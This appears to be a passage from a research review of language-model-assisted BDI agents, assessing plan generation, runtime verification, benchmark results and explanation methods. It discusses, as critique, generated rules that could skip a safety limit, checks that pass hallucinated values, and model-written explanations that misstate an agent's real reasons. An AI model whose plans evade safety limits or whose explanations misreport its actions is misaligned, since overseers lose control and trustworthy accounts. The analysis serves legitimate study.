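| No descriptions | 0% | 0% | 7% | 0% |
| Descriptions | 63% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Descriptions and remarks | 80% | 80% | 66% | 11% |

DeepSeek V3 succeeded in two of five runs in the conference paper. Here, with the fullest prompt, it tied with GPT-4.1, and both succeeded every time at the lowest temperature.

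The results vary more between the rows of the table than between most of its columns. In these runs, the names of goals and actions were almost useless on their own, although Ciatto and colleagues had started from the idea that a language model might be able to plan from them. The descriptions also contain part of the answer. The one for `reach(Object)` defines an object as reached when `there_is(Object, here)` holds, which is the condition of the first rule in the example. So the programmer no longer writes the plan, but still has to explain the domain well enough for someone else to write it.

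A plan can also succeed without being good. Battistini's grid had 25 cells, with the robot starting in the middle and home in a corner. With hand-written rules, the robot took an average of 33 steps to get home. In successful runs, it averaged 38 steps with DeepSeek's rules and 1,033 with GPT-4.1's. A robot that wanders at random will eventually reach home, and that counts as much toward the success rate as a sensible search.

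All these models were released in 2025 or earlier, and today's best models would probably solve this grid easily. Neither study tested how well a model writes rules for an agent with dozens of existing plans and several goals at once, and solving the grid would not show that.

### Variables, and words used wrongly

GPT-4.1, the most successful model, and Gemini, the least successful, both used variables in every rule they wrote, so they were equally general by this measure. Gemini wrote more rules with variables only because it wrote more rules overall, 3.8 per run compared with GPT-4.1's two. This removes much of the paradox that Ciatto and colleagues see in Gemini writing the most rules with variables yet succeeding least.

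There is also no reason to expect variables to help with this task. The robot only ever had to reach home, so a rule for `reach(home)` was as useful as one for `reach(Obj)`. Variables can even do harm, since replacing `move(north)` with `move(Dir)` makes the step fail unless an earlier condition or step has given `Dir` a value. The paper doesn't say how often this caused Gemini's failures.

Variables are supposed to make rules reusable, and one of the paper's research questions is whether language models can write reusable plans. Ciatto and colleagues conclude that they can, with large differences between models. But the experiment gave the agent only one goal, reaching home, so it did not test whether the same rules would work for a second goal, such as reaching a box.

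The counts of misused goals and beliefs, which the paper calls semantic misalignment, record how often a model used one of the agent's existing terms in a way that didn't fit the programmer's description. For instance, a rule that used `reach(box)` to mean taking one step towards the box would misuse the term, because the description says that the robot must end up in the same cell. Correct use of the vocabulary was evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for success on this grid, since GPT-4.1 averaged one misused goal per run and always succeeded, while Gemini misused no goals or beliefs and nearly always failed.

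The rule that misuses `reach(box)` might get the robot home today, but a programmer reading it would misunderstand it, and another rule that relies on the proper meaning could go wrong later. The counts in Battistini's thesis are harder to interpret, since he says the high figures for beliefs often reflect beliefs that the model invented but never used.

Both studies also had a language model score how similar the generated rules were to rules written by experts. In the conference paper, GPT-4.1 scored highest, with 0.60 out of 1. In the thesis, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was also the judge, got the highest average similarity score and the lowest success rate.

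### Controllable, predictable and explainable?

Ciatto and colleagues write that they built plan generation into the BDI architecture instead of replacing it, with the goal of preserving the "controllability, predictability, and explainability" of the agent's behaviour. Battistini goes further in the thesis, stating that the design does preserve all three.

The case for predictability is the weakest. Ciatto and colleagues say that programmers of classical BDI agents have to anticipate every situation, which makes the agents predictable and controllable but inflexible. An agent that writes plans for situations nobody anticipated must lose some of that predictability. The experiment shows this loss, since three of the four models solved the task in some runs and failed it in others. But the uncertainty is confined to writing the rules. Once a rule is in the library, a person can read it before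 a conventional interpreter executes it.

Programmers still decide which actions exist, and they can choose the model and its settings for the whole system, for one agent or for a single plan. But in a BDI program, many of the restrictions on an action are in the plan rules that use it, and a new rule can use the same action without those restrictions.

Suppose the beer robot's owner asks it to cheer him up, and it has no rule for that. The model writes a rule that uses three of the robot's existing actions to open the fridge, get a beer and hand it over. The daily limit doesn't apply to this rule because it is in the context condition of the old one. The model might not have access to that condition, since the prompt template in the thesis lists existing rules only by their triggering events. If the new rule instead contained the known subgoal `!has(owner,beer)`, the old rule would take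 over and the limit would hold. A safety limit can therefore depend on the constraint about reusing known goals, which the program doesn't enforce. With an agent like this, it would be wiser to build the limit into the action that hands over the beer.

The prototype weakens another form of control by ignoring the source labels on beliefs when it checks a generated rule's conditions. As a result, such a rule can't give the robot's own observations more weight than another agent's reports.

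A generated rule is as readable as any other. The program also stores the goal that led to the request and the settings used, so a programmer can find out where the rule came from. It does not record why the model chose the rule's conditions and steps.

The experiment measured whether the robot got home and what its rules looked like, and did not test any of this. The agent had no hand-written rules that new ones could undermine and no action it ought to avoid, and nobody asked people to predict or explain its behaviour. Ciatto and colleagues don't claim to have verified anything, and they list run-time validation and verification as future work. Battistini points out that a generated rule can run without a failed step and still not achieve its goal, because nothing checks the result. A proof about the original plan library would not cover generated rules, just as it would not cover rules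 that arrive through `tellHow`.

### An agent that also writes its own goals and code

In *Self-Evolving Software Agents*, Robol and Giorgini (2026) removed the restriction to known actions. Their agent has an ordinary BDI loop and a separate "evolution module" that uses a language model. When the agent perceives something it can't interpret or use, the module can write new goals, new ways of reasoning about perceptions, and code for new actions. The agent tries these out in its environment and keeps only what works.

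The prototype runs in a simulated world that it shares with other agents, inspired by the Deliveroo.js software framework. It starts with a text description of the world, a minimal set of programming interfaces, and no goals of its own. Robol and Giorgini report that it discovered workable goals and wrote code to pursue them, but their short paper gives no success rates, so it is evidence only that this can happen.

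They also write that keeping the evolution module apart from the reasoning loop "preserves behavioural coherence". Their results so far suggest otherwise. They found problems with stability and with what they call behavioural inheritance, meaning that the agent does not reliably carry useful behaviour forward as it changes. The agent also became less robust as the environment grew more complex. Separating the modules doesn't help much if one of them can rewrite what the other runs on. Testing new code by running it is acceptable only where mistakes do little harm, as in a simulation. JaKtA's generated rules are tested this way too, but they can only combine actions that a programmer has written.

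### Asking for the next action on the web

In *The Gap Between BDI Agents and Semantic Hypermedia* (2025), Burattini, Baiardi and colleagues give two reasons why BDI agents are hard to use on the web. First, programmers write the agents' plans in advance for actions they already know, but any web page or connected device may offer an agent new actions. Second, BDI languages and web data represent knowledge differently. Burattini and colleagues propose a more modular BDI interpreter, which mainly addresses the second problem.

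In *Adaptive Planning on the Web*, Schmid, Freund and Harth (2025) tested agents that adapt their plans to the actions they find, called affordances. One version chose actions by fixed condition-action rules, and another followed suggestions from language models. The two versions had similar plan execution costs and changed their plans by similar amounts, but their performance differed greatly. In *AEPIS*, Schmid, Gui and colleagues (2025) later built a web agent that plans at run time for goals with preconditions, and compared it with a rule-based agent and one that uses a large language model.

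Ciatto and colleagues cite the affordance study as a recent proposal for letting agents consult a language model to adapt their plans. They contrast its web agent, which chooses among actions it has just discovered, with their own agent, which writes rules it can reuse. It is doubtful whether such web agents count as BDI. Burattini and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the plan generator, describe web agents that consult a language model about their next action as "not BDI". The comparison is still useful because it shows that simple rules can come close to a language model on some measures when adapting a plan.

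Esposito (2025), another master's thesis, also supports the reactive arrangement. It proposes "Cognitive Failover", in which a symbolic core handles routine behaviour and calls a language model only to plan for unexpected situations. Esposito recommends this design but does not test it. In an agent from the University of Utah, a language model writes the plans and also runs the rest of the BDI cycle.

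## Running the whole reasoning cycle in a language model

The Utah agent answers questions that require looking things up and doing sums. Ordinary code runs its loop and stores its beliefs, intention and plans. A language model produces almost everything the code stores. It extracts the beliefs, states the intention, chooses or writes the plan, and carries out the steps. In *A Self-Aware BDI Agent for LLM-Driven Reasoning*, Lawton, Sacharny and Henderson (2026) present the agent as the first phase of a larger project. They started from NatBDI and set out to remove two of its limits: people have to write its plan rules, and each rule fits only the task it names.

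Their argument for a BDI design is that errors build up. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time, its chance of getting through 30 steps without a mistake is

$$0.9^{30}\approx 0.04$$

or 4%, unless something outside the model catches the mistakes. The value of the design therefore depends largely on which mistakes its checks can catch.

### Seven phases and a run to the Moon

The paper's running example comes from GAIA, a benchmark of questions for AI assistants. The question is how many thousand hours the marathon runner Eliud Kipchoge would need to cover the distance to the Moon at its closest, if he could keep up his record pace indefinitely. The expected answer is 17. The agent works through seven phases:

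1. **Perceive.** The model reads the question and writes a desire, which is the goal in a sentence, and two kinds of belief. Schema beliefs describe the type of problem without names or numbers, for example that it involves a ratio. Ground beliefs are named values.
2. **Formalize.** The model turns the desire into an intention. This has a type label and a condition for success, here `ground_belief(final_answer) is known`.
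3. **Deliberate.** The model receives the whole plan library in one prompt and picks a plan that fits. If none does, it writes one.
4. **Execute.** For each step, the model can search the web, run commands and read files until it reports that it has finished or runs out of turns. It returns new ground beliefs.
5. **Verify.** The program tests the step's postcondition, which is what the plan requires to hold after the step. If the test fails, the agent returns to phase 3 with the beliefs it has collected.
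6. **Satisfy.** After the last step, the program tests the intention's own condition. If it doesn't hold, the agent plans again, up to a set number of times.
7. **Review.** After every three intentions, by default, the model looks at how often each plan has succeeded, and keeps, revises or removes it.

The plan for the Moon question has five steps. This version is reworded, with the belief that each step must produce after the arrow:

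```
S1  look up Kipchoge's marathon pace, km/h   -> denominator
S2  look up the Moon's smallest distance     -> numerator
S3  divide numerator by denominator          -> raw_result
S4  round that to the nearest 1000 hours     -> rounded_result
S5  give rounded_result as the final answer  -> final_answer
```

The first two steps run at the same time, and each of the others waits for its inputs.

The plan uses general names such as `numerator`, which should make it reusable, but its first two steps name Kipchoge and the Moon. Lawton and colleagues give the example of reusing it for a snail crossing the Sahara, which also requires two values, a division and rounding. An agent that followed the plan for the snail would look up a marathon pace. The plan would give the wrong answer even to the Moon question if followed exactly, because step 4 produces 17,000 and the expected answer is 17.

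The sample beliefs from the first phase also have problems. The distance and the running speed are both named `target_entity`. The program overwrites an existing belief when a step returns a new one with the same name, so if it treats these two the same way, the agent loses the distance. Neither belief contains a number yet, and the "value" of the distance is the label `earth_moon_distance`.

### What is self-aware about it

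Lawton and colleagues use "architectural self-awareness" to mean that the prompts explain how the program will use each output. For instance, the prompt for phase 2 describes the tests the program can run, so that the model writes a success condition a program can check instead of "the task has been completed". This is sensible prompt design, and it doesn't require the model to have any self-knowledge.

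The phase 1 prompt includes an explanation that doesn't match the program. According to this explanation, natural language inference will compare the schema beliefs with the stored plans, as in NatBDI. In phase 3, however, the program matches them with a single prompt to the language model, so it doesn't produce NatBDI's readable table of verdicts.

Lawton and colleagues write that the principle reduces parsing errors and silent hallucinations, but they leave a comparison with ordinary prompts for a later experiment. Some of the failures they found are ones the principle should prevent, such as a step that stores its result under a name the rest of the plan doesn't use.

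### What "verified" means here

Lawton and colleagues describe a "three-tier independent verification system". It is independent because the program ignores a step's own report of success and runs its own test. The program has three kinds of test and uses the first that applies. The last column of the table shows what each test would do if the agent had stored the speed of light as Kipchoge's pace.

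| Tier | Test | Kipchoge runs at 1,079,252,849 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A pattern match looks for a belief with the required name | Accepts it |
| 2 | The model translates the condition and the beliefs into a Prolog program, and a Prolog interpreter runs the query | Rejects it only if the model has written a rule that excludes such a speed |
| 3 | The model reads the condition and the agent's state, and answers true or false | May reject it |

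The example is real. In a run without stored plans, the agent's first step searched for the speed of light in kilometres per hour instead of a marathon pace, and the final answer was 0.0003561723 hours, or about 1.3 seconds. The agent apparently got the distance wrong as well, since

$$\frac{384{,}400\ \text{km}}{1{,}079{,}252{,}849\ \text{km/h}}\approx 0.0003561723\ \text{h}$$

and 384,400 km is the Moon's average distance, not its smallest. Lawton and colleagues put the answer five orders of magnitude away from 17, but 17 is in thousands of hours. In the same units, the error is nearly eight orders of magnitude.

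If the postconditions were like those in the plan above, both wrong values would pass, because the program would check only that beliefs called `denominator` and `numerator` exist. About 90% of postconditions have this form, because the prompts encourage it. In these cases, "verified" means that the agent has recorded something under the expected name, whether or not it is true.

Lawton and colleagues point out that the test uses no tokens and "cannot be hallucinated". This is true of the test, but the belief it checks can still be a hallucination. The model also influences both sides of the comparison, since it writes the postcondition in phase 3 and supplies the belief in phase 4.

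The test does catch a missing or misnamed result, which would otherwise leave a later step without its input. But it is less reliable when the agent plans again, because the agent keeps its old beliefs. For example, a first attempt might store the speed of light as `denominator` and then fail at a later step. If the second attempt searches for the pace and finds nothing, the step still passes because `denominator` is already in the store.

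A Prolog query is a stricter test in principle, because it succeeds only if the conclusion follows from the facts and rules in the program. But the model has written the facts, the rules and the query, so a wrong fact can produce a wrong conclusion even when the logic is valid. The agent rarely reaches this tier, and when it does, the interpreter often can't run the model's code because of undefined predicates or arithmetic expressions. A rule that a runner's speed must be below 45 km/h would rule out a runner moving at the speed of light, but it would need a numerical comparison.

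The third tier might have been the best at catching this mistake, because even a small model would probably reject a billion kilometres per hour as a running speed. But it is used only if the first two tiers don't apply, and the prompts steer almost every condition towards the first. Developers could improve the first tier with little effort by attaching a plausible range to each expected value. Checking the unit would not be enough, because the speed of light was also in kilometres per hour.

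The test of the whole goal is no stricter, since it requires only that a belief called `final_answer` exists. The loop also ends if a step prints "FINAL ANSWER" followed by a value. The agent that answered 0.0003561723 hours therefore met its own criterion for achieving its intention. All three tiers are runtime checks rather than proofs.

### Five right answers out of 53

Lawton and colleagues tested the agent with Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, on all 53 level-1 questions in GAIA's public validation set. *Agent KB* (2025) describes this level as basic tasks that need simple reasoning or straightforward retrieval.

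| Run | Attempts per question | Stored plans at the start | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Three | 0 | 7 (13.2%) |
| Seeded | One | 52 | 5 (9.4%) |
| Non-seeded | One | 0 | 5 (9.4%) |

The simulation's score is higher partly because it counts a question as solved if any of the three attempts was right. After a wrong answer, a language model also revised the plan for the next round. Retrying only after a wrong answer requires someone to know the right one, which a person with a real question doesn't. The agent solved six questions in the first round, one more in the second and none in the third. Lawton and colleagues conclude that iterative self-correction is effective, but one extra question could be luck on a second try. For five correct answers out of 53, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 21%, so the runs don't show a difference between the three modes on first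 attempts.

The stored plans made no difference to the score, even though they came from the simulation, which used the same 53 questions. Lawton and colleagues attribute this partly to too little overlap between the stored plans and the types of question, but the overlap could hardly have been greater with identical questions. The library contained 52 plans, almost one per question, which suggests that few plans served for more than one question.

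They also argue that the stored plans improved the reasoning in ways the score doesn't capture. On the Moon question, the seeded agent looked up Kipchoge's pace and the Moon's smallest distance and answered 16.95. Exact-match scoring marked this wrong, though it is far better than 1.3 seconds. But the printed plan includes instructions to look up exactly those two things, so the improvement shows that the agent can use a plan for a question it has seen before, not that a plan carries over to the snail question.

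The most common failure was bad retrieval, where a search returned nothing or something irrelevant and the error spread through the later steps. The agent also tended to search the web for data that was in a file attached to the question. Other runs failed because of arithmetic mistakes, such as cutting off decimals, or because a step needed a belief that an earlier step had stored under another name. Some answers were nearly right but in the wrong format. Lawton and colleagues give no counts of these failures. They call it a "verification false positive" when a step reports success but the program finds no belief with the right name. The false positive is the step's own report, which the program's test correctly rejects. They have no separate category for a wrong value that passes the test.

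For comparison, Lawton and colleagues put human performance on level 1 at about 95% and early GPT-4 agents at about 30%. In *Agent Behavior as Code* (2026), two agents each solved 86.8% of the same 53 questions. The top entry on the official GAIA leaderboard, from June 2026, scored 97.85% on level 1 of the separate test set, whose answers are private. The organisers have closed the leaderboard for the validation set because it was no longer informative.

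Much of the gap must come from the small model. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) reports that an unmodified Qwen3-8B, with different software around it, scored 5.0% on 127 GAIA questions. Fine-tuning can raise the score a great deal. In *Don't Lose the Thread* (2026), a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B averaged 47.1% on level 1 over eight runs. The best run scored 53.8%, which is 21 out of 39, so the question set was probably smaller and may have left out questions with attached files. The Utah agent's 9.4% is within the range one might expect from the unmodified model, with or without a BDI loop.

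Lawton and colleagues say that the accuracy isn't a fair measure of BDI, because the agent uses its tools so badly. That is reasonable, but it leaves them without evidence that the loop helps. The obvious comparison is the same model with the same three tools and no loop. Their test program can swap one agent for another, yet none of the follow-up experiments they propose removes the loop. Such a test matters because the loop gives the model more opportunities to go wrong. When the agent has to write its own plan, the Moon question takes at least nine model outputs: the beliefs, the intention, the search for a plan, the plan and five steps. If each were independently right 90% of the time, all nine would be right only 39% of the time, and the checks improve on this only when they can detect the error.

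To address some of these weaknesses, Lawton and colleagues plan to add a lasting store of beliefs that records each belief's source and resolves conflicts, a layer that checks for consistency before the agent commits to an intention, and points at which a person has to approve a decision. They also want to split plans into smaller steps that each retrieve one value from one source. This would make a bad retrieval easier to locate, though the program would still have to detect the error.

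### BDI terms without a BDI interpreter

*Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) says that BDI should add explicit rules to a generative model. The model may propose beliefs and draft plans, but the surrounding program must use those rules to decide when a goal becomes an intention, whether circumstances still support that intention, and when to reconsider it. The Utah agent has rules for replanning but doesn't yet choose between goals, since the one desire it extracts from a question automatically becomes its intention. Many other systems called BDI have none of these rules and mention beliefs, desires and intentions only in a prompt.

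Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2023), in *A Structured Prompting based on Belief-Desire-Intention Model*, organised a GPT-4 prompt around beliefs, desires and intentions. They wanted the agent to plan helpful actions without waiting for a request and to give users the reasons for its plans. BDI serves here only as a way of arranging text, and no separate program holds the model to an intention or detects when it drops one. Jang and colleagues claim, based on preliminary experiments, that their method makes planning more transparent and improves explanations. A reader can see the beliefs and desires in the text, but the model writes the explanation as well as the plan.

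A recent social simulation reduces the idea to a formula. *From Blueprint to Reality* (2026) defines an agent's action as

$$Act \leftarrow BDI(f, B, D, I, S, M)$$

where $B$, $D$ and $I$ are the beliefs, desires and intentions, $S$ is the agent's place in a social structure, $M$ is its memory, and $f$ is a language model. The beliefs and desires describe such things as a person's education and wish for family recognition. They give the model material for a plausible decision, but the formula contains no rule that would keep the agent to an earlier intention.

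A more elaborate version comes from work on AIWolf, a competition for programs that play Werewolf. In this party game, players try to find out who is secretly a werewolf. Gondo and colleagues (2024) put BDI logic notation into a language model's prompts to test its logical reasoning, and measured how often the agents won and voted against werewolves in five-player games. Harada and Kano (2025), in *Intent-driven AIWolf Agents with Hierarchical BDI Model and Personality*, describe that work as adding notation to prompts and aim to go beyond it.

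Their own Werewolf agent has two layers. A "macro" layer derives a personality from a short profile and picks long-term aims from a prepared bank of standard tactics. A "micro" layer handles each turn. Ordinary code handles part of this, such as storing how far the agent trusts each player and using a fixed order of priority to choose which of the last five remarks to answer. The agent's intention is only a plan for its next remark, and the model writes a new one every turn, whereas an intention in Jason can last for many turns. Any lasting commitment in the Werewolf agent has to come from the long-term aims, which the prompts encourage the model to follow.

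Harada and Kano claim that this design keeps the agent's strategy consistent, and report a 14.1% improvement in ratings of how human-like it is. They compared it with an agent that made its decisions with a single prompt. Both agents used GPT-4o, and GPT-5 ranked the teams. The new agent also had a personality, a bank of tactics and several more model calls per turn, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from BDI.

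Walker, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Conv-BDI*, use the BDI terms most loosely. They add a purpose and behavioural guidelines to BDI and offer the result as a way to describe any conversational agent. Where a single neural network does everything, its parameters count as its beliefs. A chatbot can then have beliefs that nobody can look up, so calling it a BDI agent implies nothing about whether people can inspect it. The framework is meant to help designers compare chatbots, and it may still do that.

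### Guessing another agent's beliefs

The terms can also describe what one agent attributes to another. In *ToM-agent*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) studied theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want, by having two language-model agents talk to each other. Agent A received a written belief, desire and intention, and spoke accordingly. Agent B couldn't see these, so it kept three guesses at them, each with a confidence score, and based its replies on the most likely one.

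To improve its guesses, B predicted A's next remark and compared the prediction with what A actually said. In the full method, B also considered what A might have said if the guess were wrong, and checked whether that was closer to the real remark. Calling B a BDI agent means only that it sorts its guesses into beliefs, desires and intentions and updates them, not that it has a plan of its own.

Yang and colleagues asked three people to compare B's final guesses with A's actual texts. They report F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number with a maximum of 1. The columns for F1 and recall appear to be swapped, because F1 has to lie between precision and recall. In conversations about emotional support, with GPT-4, the full method raised F1 from 0.36 to 0.46 for beliefs and from 0.33 to 0.39 for desires, but lowered it from 0.32 to 0.31 for intentions.

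The paper also reports that B's guesses made conversations more successful. With GPT-4, the success rate rose from 43% to 55% for emotional support, and from 45% to 55% when B was trying to persuade A of something. If each figure comes from 100 dialogues, either difference alone could be due to chance, although the results with GPT-3.5 point the same way. Oddly, a dialogue counted as successful if agent A judged, within ten turns, that B had understood it. When the annotators assessed these judgements for GPT-4 with the full method, F1 ranged from 0.27 to 0.54. Yang and colleagues write that their agent can "grasp the underlying reasons" for its partner's behaviour, but the scores support only the weaker claim that B guesses A's beliefs and desires somewhat better with the full method, and is still often wrong.

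### An ontology in the prompt

In computing, an ontology is a formal vocabulary, with classes of things, relations between them, and rules for combining them. *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues, 2025) presents one for BDI with 22 classes and 71 relations. One of its rules is that nothing can be both a belief and a desire. A developer can use it to record which belief motivated a desire, which desire an intention fulfils, when each was valid, and what justified it. Descriptions of an agent must then keep these distinctions clear, but a separate system has to make the agent act.

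Zuppiroli and colleagues tested whether the ontology helps a language model by giving GPT-4o 13 small problems based on everyday to-do lists, with and without the ontology in the prompt. Nine problems were about spotting inconsistencies. In two of them, GPT-4o found an inconsistency with the ontology that it missed without it, and in the other seven it reached the same conclusions either way. With both prompts, it noticed that nobody can check into a hotel while at home. With the ontology, it also classed buying water filters at work as a contradiction. People can order water filters online at work, but the contradiction was counted as a success in the test.

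The other four problems involved writing a structured description of an agent's reasoning. In one, a banking app reports that somebody has requested $250, and GPT-4o describes how this leads to a belief, a desire to pay and an intention to pay. Zuppiroli and colleagues call the result a coherent reasoning chain, but as printed it contains a loop, in which the intention triggers the process that generates the intention. The hotel example shows that putting the ontology in the prompt doesn't enforce it. GPT-4o writes the relation `fulfills`, while the ontology spells it `fulfils`, so a program that looked up which desire the intention fulfils would find nothing. A simple program could catch this by comparing every relation with the ontology's list.

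Zuppiroli and colleagues call the experiment a proof of feasibility, with a small sample and a partly qualitative assessment, and say that it doesn't fully separate the effect of the ontology from that of the prompt. They claim that the ontology can sometimes make the model's account of contradictions and mental states more explicit and easier to audit. The examples support this, since the loop and the misspelling are much easier to find in structured statements than they would be in prose. They also note that they deliberately left out a rule against incompatible intentions, so that an agent can hold conflicting intentions before it commits to one. Some other program or model therefore has to detect the conflict.

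In a second application, the ontology does connect to a running agent, but that agent uses no language model. SEMAS, a platform with rules much like Jason's, turns data about Italian scholars and their co-authors into beliefs and applies its rules to search for promising affiliations. The beliefs determine which rules run.

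## Explanations and whether they report the real reasons

Researchers who combine language models with BDI agents often claim that the resulting agents are explainable. The claim rests mostly on the record of events, beliefs and selected plan rules that conventional BDI interpreters could already keep before language models. A program can use that record to answer "why did you do that?", and a programmer can check the answer against it.

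### Following an action back to its cause

Dennis and Oren (2022), in *Explaining BDI agent behaviour through dialogue*, turned the record into a conversation. One participant has the agent's actual record. The other, normally a person, has expectations about what the agent should have done. Each question leads one step further back:

1. "Why this action?" The answer names the plan that triggered it.
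2. "Why this plan?" The answer lists the beliefs that made it applicable.
3. "Why this belief?" The answer gives either a perception or an earlier plan that added the belief. If it was a plan, the questions continue from step 2.

People can also ask why something didn't happen. In one example dialogue, a rover stops at a waypoint instead of driving on to take a sample, and the human names the plan that should have moved it. Both agree that the rover was at the waypoint and had the goal of going further, but the human assumed that the terrain was safe, while the rover had perceived at time 15 that it wasn't. The dialogue ends when they find this difference. Other dialogues can end when they find that one side doesn't know about a plan, or that they disagree over which plan has priority.

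Dennis and Oren proved that every such dialogue ends, and that if the two sides disagree about an action, some dialogue will reach the difference in plans, priorities or perceptions that caused the disagreement. The proofs assume that both sides apply the rules of the programming language correctly, which a person may not do. The "human" in the sample dialogues is a second program, and no people took part in the tests. Dennis and Oren selected these short dialogues from a large number, many of which contained pointless digressions, and proposed asking only about points of disagreement.

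*AgentSpeaX*, a 2026 workshop paper by Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues, uses Jason and adds two performatives to KQML. `AskWhy` requests the reasons for a past action, and `TellWhy` returns them. A separate program works out the reasons from a time-stamped record. In the case study, a cleaning robot picks up garbage at time 2. The answer lists its belief that there was garbage at its location, the goals it was pursuing, and the condition that ruled out the alternative plan of moving on. The time stamps matter because the robot runs the same plans repeatedly. At time 1, for example, it had found no garbage and moved on.

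Winikoff and colleagues translated the robot's record into the explainer's format by hand. Their explainer can unfold a rule only if the rule is simple and all its premises are stored beliefs. For the beer robot, it could report that `too_much(beer)` held, but not the number of beers that made it true.

Even a faithful answer may not tell people what they want to know. Yan and colleagues give the example of asking why the beer robot told its owner `too_much(beer)`. For software designers, the answer is that the robot was handling a failed goal with the plan "too_much_beer". An end user would want to hear about the daily limit, but Yan and colleagues leave explanations for end users to future work.

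### What ChatBDI explains

ChatBDI's explanations come from the plan library instead of a record of past decisions. When a user asks how an agent handles an event, ChatBDInt sends the agent an `askHow` message, gets a plan rule back, and asks a language model to describe the rule.

Gatti and colleagues demonstrated three kinds of question with the domestic robot. A user asked which agents were in the system, and ChatBDInt answered. The user then asked an agent what it could do, and it listed the events its plan rules handle, repeating itself where several rules handle the same event. Finally, the user asked how it handles `has(owner,beer)`, and the answer gave the conditions and actions of each relevant rule. In the auction, a user got a list of the agents and a description of the plans of a bidder called bob.

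These answers would help someone who has inherited an old Jason program and wants to know what it can do. But Gatti and colleagues also write that users can ask agents about their "behavior and decisions", and a description of a plan doesn't explain a decision. For example, it wouldn't explain to an owner who has had eleven beers today why the robot refuses to bring another.

| Question | Where the answer is | Correct answer |
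|---|---|---|
| How do you handle a request for beer? | The plan library | The robot brings one if there is beer in the fridge and the owner hasn't had too much |
| Why didn't you bring me one just now? | The record of this request | There was beer in the fridge, but today's count of 11 was above the limit of 10 |

The first answer would be the same if the fridge had been empty, so it can't explain the refusal. It may also leave out the apology, because the apology is in a separate rule for the failed goal, and a question about the goal itself wouldn't retrieve that rule. A language model could guess which condition had failed, but the owner couldn't tell that guess from a report of the real reason.

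ChatBDI's three designers evidently see the gap, since they also co-wrote *AgentSpeaX*, which argues that explanations should account for what an agent actually did rather than what its plans suggest it should have done. Connecting the new explainer to ChatBDI is future work. ChatBDI could then base its explanations on a record of what the agent did, but an explanation could still be wrong if its wording misstated the record or if a recorded belief was false from the start.

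### A correct record, badly paraphrased

Suppose the owner has had ten beers, the robot brings an eleventh because of the slip in its code, and the owner asks why. The record shows that beer was available, the limit is 10, and `too_much(beer)` did not hold. The accurate explanation is that the robot refuses only when the count is greater than 10, and the count was exactly 10.

A language model could easily write, "There was beer in the fridge, and you were still under your daily limit of ten." This explanation is fluent and almost right, but the owner had already reached the limit. It describes the rule the programmer meant to write, so a programmer who relied on it would miss the mistake in the actual rule, even though the record contains everything needed to find it.

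Gatti and colleagues' published algorithm sends the model's sentence to the user without comparing it with the plan rule, so the sentence could misstate the rule. A developer could avoid this by using fixed sentence patterns, though the language would be stiffer, or could show the recorded beliefs next to the model's sentence. Current models would probably paraphrase most short rules correctly, but ChatBDI's tests give no error rate for explanations.

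### A false belief in the record

The second problem begins before the agent makes any decision. Suppose the fridge is empty and the owner types, "Tell me if there's beer in the fridge." The language model misclassifies this as a statement and sends it with `tell`, so the robot adds `available(beer,fridge)` to its beliefs, with the owner as the source. When the owner later asks for a beer, the robot goes to the fridge, opens it and finds no beer.

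- "Why did you go to the fridge?" "To get you a beer."
- "Why did you think there was any?" "You told me so."

The first answer is true. The second matches the record, but the owner never said that. The explanation correctly reports how the robot chose its plan, because the false belief did make the rule applicable, but it is wrong about where the belief came from.

Dennis and Oren's method would not uncover the mistake. Their dialogue stops at a perception because perceptions come from outside the agent, and a message from the translator would enter the record in much the same way. The risk is realistic because wrong performatives were common in ChatBDI's tests.

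A developer could solve much of the problem by storing the owner's original sentence alongside the source label, with a note that a language model translated it. The answer to the second question would then quote that sentence, and the owner would see the mistake immediately.

NatBDI's readable record has a similar gap, since RoBERTa's verdicts come without reasons. In Dennis and Oren's dialogue, if a language model had written the plan rule, the person would probably reply that the plan isn't in their own library, and the dialogue would end without explaining why the model wrote it.

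### Comparing the wording with the record

*Blending Ontologies and Language Models to Generate Sound and Natural Robot Explanations* (Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues, 2026) compares a language model's explanations with the records they are based on. The robot, which is not a BDI agent, inspects metal cases with a person and stores its experiences in a formal vocabulary. A conventional program turns the stored facts into a long account comparing two of the robot's plans, and a language model rewrites this account.

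At the highest level of detail, the rewritten explanations were 93% shorter on average and scored 76% better for readability. Listening to one would take 55 seconds instead of 12 minutes.

The evidence of faithfulness is much weaker. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues conclude that the explanations are semantically faithful because the cosine similarity between the two versions was always above 0.7, out of a maximum of 1. But cosine similarity mainly measures whether two texts are about the same things. If the model wrote that the first plan was slower when the record listed it as faster, the score would probably hardly change. A text that drops 93% of the original may also leave out the reason that mattered. A better check would break each explanation into separate statements and compare each one with the stored facts.

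### What people make of explanations

In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025) asked 33 people from universities about a robot that helps in a kitchen. In one scenario, the user asks the robot to load cups from the table into the dishwasher, and it goes to the dishwasher first. The useful explanation is that the robot can't open the dishwasher with its hands full. Participants rated six kinds of explanation from 1 to 5.

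| The explanation contains | Average usefulness |
|---|---|
| The key facts behind the action | 4.38 |
| The key facts and a redundant action | 4.06 |
| Many current beliefs | 3.88 |
| Many current intentions | 3.34 |
| Only the high-level goal | 1.59 |
| Only the action | 1.53 |

The low score for goals gives designers a reason to be cautious about explanations that cite goals. The developer-level explanations in the prototype by Yan and colleagues cite the goal nearest to the event. Developers may find that useful, but the people in this survey would not.

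Participants were also more likely to want an explanation when an action surprised them. Wang and colleagues write that each extra point of surprise, on a five-point scale, made people more than three times as likely to want one, but their figure of 3.30 is an odds ratio, so the probability rises by less. If the published coefficients apply to the raw scale, about 42% of people who weren't surprised at all wanted an explanation, compared with 71% at the next point and 89% at the middle of the scale.

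The researchers used these results to design two algorithms for Jason. One triggers an explanation when the robot's next action is not among those a user would expect to follow the last one. The other collects the relevant conditions from the robot's current intentions. Because the survey came first, participants rated prepared examples rather than the algorithms' output. They rated how useful the explanations were and had no record to compare them with, so an equally specific but false explanation might have scored just as well.

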